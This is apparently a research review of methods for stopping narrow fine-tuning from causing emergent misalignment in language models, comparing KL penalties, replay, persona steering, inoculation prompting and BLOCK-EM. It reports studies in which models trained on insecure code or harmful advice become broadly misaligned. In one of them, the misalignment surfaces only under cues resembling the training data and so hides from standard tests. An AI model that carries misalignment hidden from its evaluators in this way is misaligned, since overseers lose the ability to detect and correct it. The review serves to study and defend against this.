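Persona steering hadn't interfered with learning harmless tasks in supervised fine-tuning, but here, in reinforcement learning, it prevented learning altogether, and at the higher strength the model lost maths ability. A likely reason is that in supervised fine-tuning the steered model only has to predict correct answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning it has to write the answers itself with the vector added, and if few of them are correct, it has little to learn from.

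This is a weaker test of new learning than the swapped operators, since the model could already solve two thirds of the problems. Up to 5 of the reward's 9.5 points were also for following the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. The researchers didn't measure misalignment in these models or test selected replay, so the experiment compares only learning.

### Where to compute a KL penalty

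An earlier comparison of seven methods, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, July 2025), reached a much more favourable conclusion about KL penalties. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on everything else. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization (DPO) gave the best trade-off between learning the narrow behaviour and staying aligned. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods they plotted.

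The two groups computed the penalty on different data:

- Kaczér and colleagues: task error + λ · KL divergence on the customer's examples
- Azarbal and colleagues: task error + β · KL divergence on separate alignment examples

A KL penalty computed on the customer's examples conflicts directly with the task, because learning that 4 + 2 is 8 lowers the task error but raises the KL divergence on the same example. If the penalty is computed on separate alignment questions, the model can change its arithmetic as long as it still answers those questions as before. Two of the continual-learning methods, learning without forgetting and dark experience replay, differ in the same way.

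This probably explains much of the disagreement, but neither group tried both versions on the same task. They also used different models, and Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. Running the swapped operators with the penalty on separate data would test the explanation directly.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a model can learn bad behaviour narrowly if training includes a KL loss. Without it, training tends to produce the general version, which fits the data better and is more stable when they perturb the model. So a KL penalty doesn't have to block narrow learning. But this result supports the explanation about data only if they computed the loss outside the narrow domain, and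 would count against it if they computed the loss on the bad advice itself.

The strength of the penalty matters too. In the sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, a weak penalty on the customer's own examples allowed nearly full learning with less general misalignment. On insecure code, λ = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% with an acquisition share of 0.97. So at least part of the poor result at λ = 0.1 comes from the strength of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

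A KL penalty on separate data wasn't best in every experiment either. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment on greatest common divisors, users in the training data who proposed an answer were always right. After training, the Gemma model was more likely to agree with answers it could identify as wrong. The protective data consisted of examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty was promising, but gradient projection, which removes the part of each task step that lies along the alignment gradient, gave the best trade-off. The error bars were wide even with six seeds.

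### Why results for replay disagree

Replay worked well for Kaczér and colleagues and badly for Azarbal and colleagues, even though both used about 300 harmless examples. For Kaczér and colleagues, random replay reduced general misalignment on the medical dataset from 19.8% to 4.4%. For Azarbal and colleagues, adding the examples to the training data made the model slightly less aligned in general. Giving the examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task.

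The choice of examples is one possible cause. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more varied safety dataset, and they studied this in a simplified version of the problem. They taught Gemma to name a colour from the position of a point and an accompanying word, then reversed the colours for words such as "happy". Gemma learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category of word dropped to zero. When they added examples with one word from another category, the model got that word right but usually improved little on other words. When they added five words from one category, some of the improvement spread to other categories, though hardly at all if the added words were negative emotions.

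It seems to matter less whether the model wrote the replay answers itself. When Kaczér and colleagues used the starting model's own answers for 5% replay, general misalignment on the 7B model averaged 2.4%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary random replay.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds that no single property of the added data explains the disagreement, and traces much of it to the test questions. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially changes the measured misalignment in both the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Kaczér and colleagues relied mainly on the standard questions, so the 94% reduction from selected replay may depend partly on question length. The paper also identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether added data will prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting harmless data to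 fall in that region reduced misalignment in both models.

Answer length in the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on a few good examples. Most of this effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Researchers running a replay experiment should therefore match the lengths of the good and bad answers, or at least report them.

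The most serious objection to replay is that it may hide misalignment from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with three seeds for each mixture. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then repeated the questions but told the models to write each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code training. The misaligned share rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

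A cue can be much less technical. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, matched GPT-4o's before this training.

Inoculation prompting had a similar problem. The training instruction brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless instructions written in a similar form. Dubiński and colleagues add that these defences often still reduced misalignment when the cue was present, so they may be worth using.

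A model of this kind clearly learned from its training data, and learned more than the narrow task required. Measuring how much it learned doesn't show whether the defence worked. Kaczér and colleagues would also need to test their models on general questions that resemble the training data, such as everyday questions with a legal or medical setting.

### Blocking chosen features, and longer training

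Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, restrain a small set of internal features instead of the model's outputs. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many parts, of which only a few are active at once. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a model on bad advice until it becomes generally misaligned, and find the features that changed most.
2. Artificially raise or lower each of these features. Keep the 20 that most reliably cause misalignment in the starting model and remove it from the misaligned one.
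3. Fine-tune the starting model again, with a penalty on the squared change in each chosen feature. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the direction linked to misalignment.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice without the penalty raised general misalignment from 0% to 40% on 29 held-out questions. At high strength, the penalty lowered misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty avoided most of the incoherence, and misalignment was still only 3%.

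One setting cut general misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only 4%, averaged over six kinds of bad training data. If the starting model showed almost none of the narrow behaviour, the acquisition share is about 0.96. Results for a version with 42 features are less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the increase in narrow behaviour over plain fine-tuning at the same penalty strength, 40% in one place and 25% in another.

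As a control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 random features. This didn't reduce misalignment, so the choice of features matters, but random features may also have changed less during training, which would have made the penalty on them weaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with persona steering, inoculation prompting and a KL penalty, and report a better trade-off between learning and reducing misalignment than any of these achieved. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually impaired learning more than their method did.

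The protection wore off with longer training. After two epochs at a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of general answers were misaligned. The blocked features stayed suppressed, but the model now produced the same behaviour in other ways. Several tests suggested that it used other features at the same layer or earlier. When the researchers also blocked features they had found in the model after misalignment returned, misalignment stayed lower but didn't disappear.

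The model had already learned the narrow behaviour after one epoch, so a failure to learn can't explain the good results at that point. But a defence may only delay the damage, and a short training run can't rule that out. Kaczér and colleagues also trained for one epoch, so their results for selected replay need to be checked with longer training too.

### Applying the four tests

The four tests lead to these verdicts on the defences against emergent misalignment:

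| Defence | Deciding evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the customer's data, λ = 0.1 | Half the narrow learning, no swapped arithmetic | Fails |
| LDIFS | No safety gap at full learning | Fails |
| Persona steering, α = 5 | Acquisition share of 0.62 on bad advice | Fails |
| Inoculation prompting, 7B | Full learning, but single runs | Cannot be told |
| Inoculation prompting, 32B | Acquisition share of at most 0.71 | Fails |
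| Selected replay, 7B | Full learning, but single runs | Cannot be told |
| KL penalty on separate data | No numerical scores for learning or safety | Cannot be told |
| BLOCK-EM, one epoch | Repeated runs, but an untuned baseline | Cannot be told |

The verdict on persona steering applies to how well it preserves narrow bad behaviour. It allowed full learning on the harmless supervised tasks, but those experiments didn't measure safety.

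Selected replay comes closest to passing. The task left the model plenty to learn, the starting scores are available, and the 7B model learned as much as it did with plain fine-tuning. The evidence lacks repeated runs, and the baseline was not tuned, since all the main experiments used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Chance is unlikely to explain a reduction of at least 92% on each of four datasets. Gentler plain fine-tuning might also reduce general misalignment, but it would have to lower the average from 18.8% to about 1% without losing the narrow behaviour. Testing with longer questions or questions that resemble the training data is more likely to change the result, because both have already changed measured misalignment in other experiments with replay.
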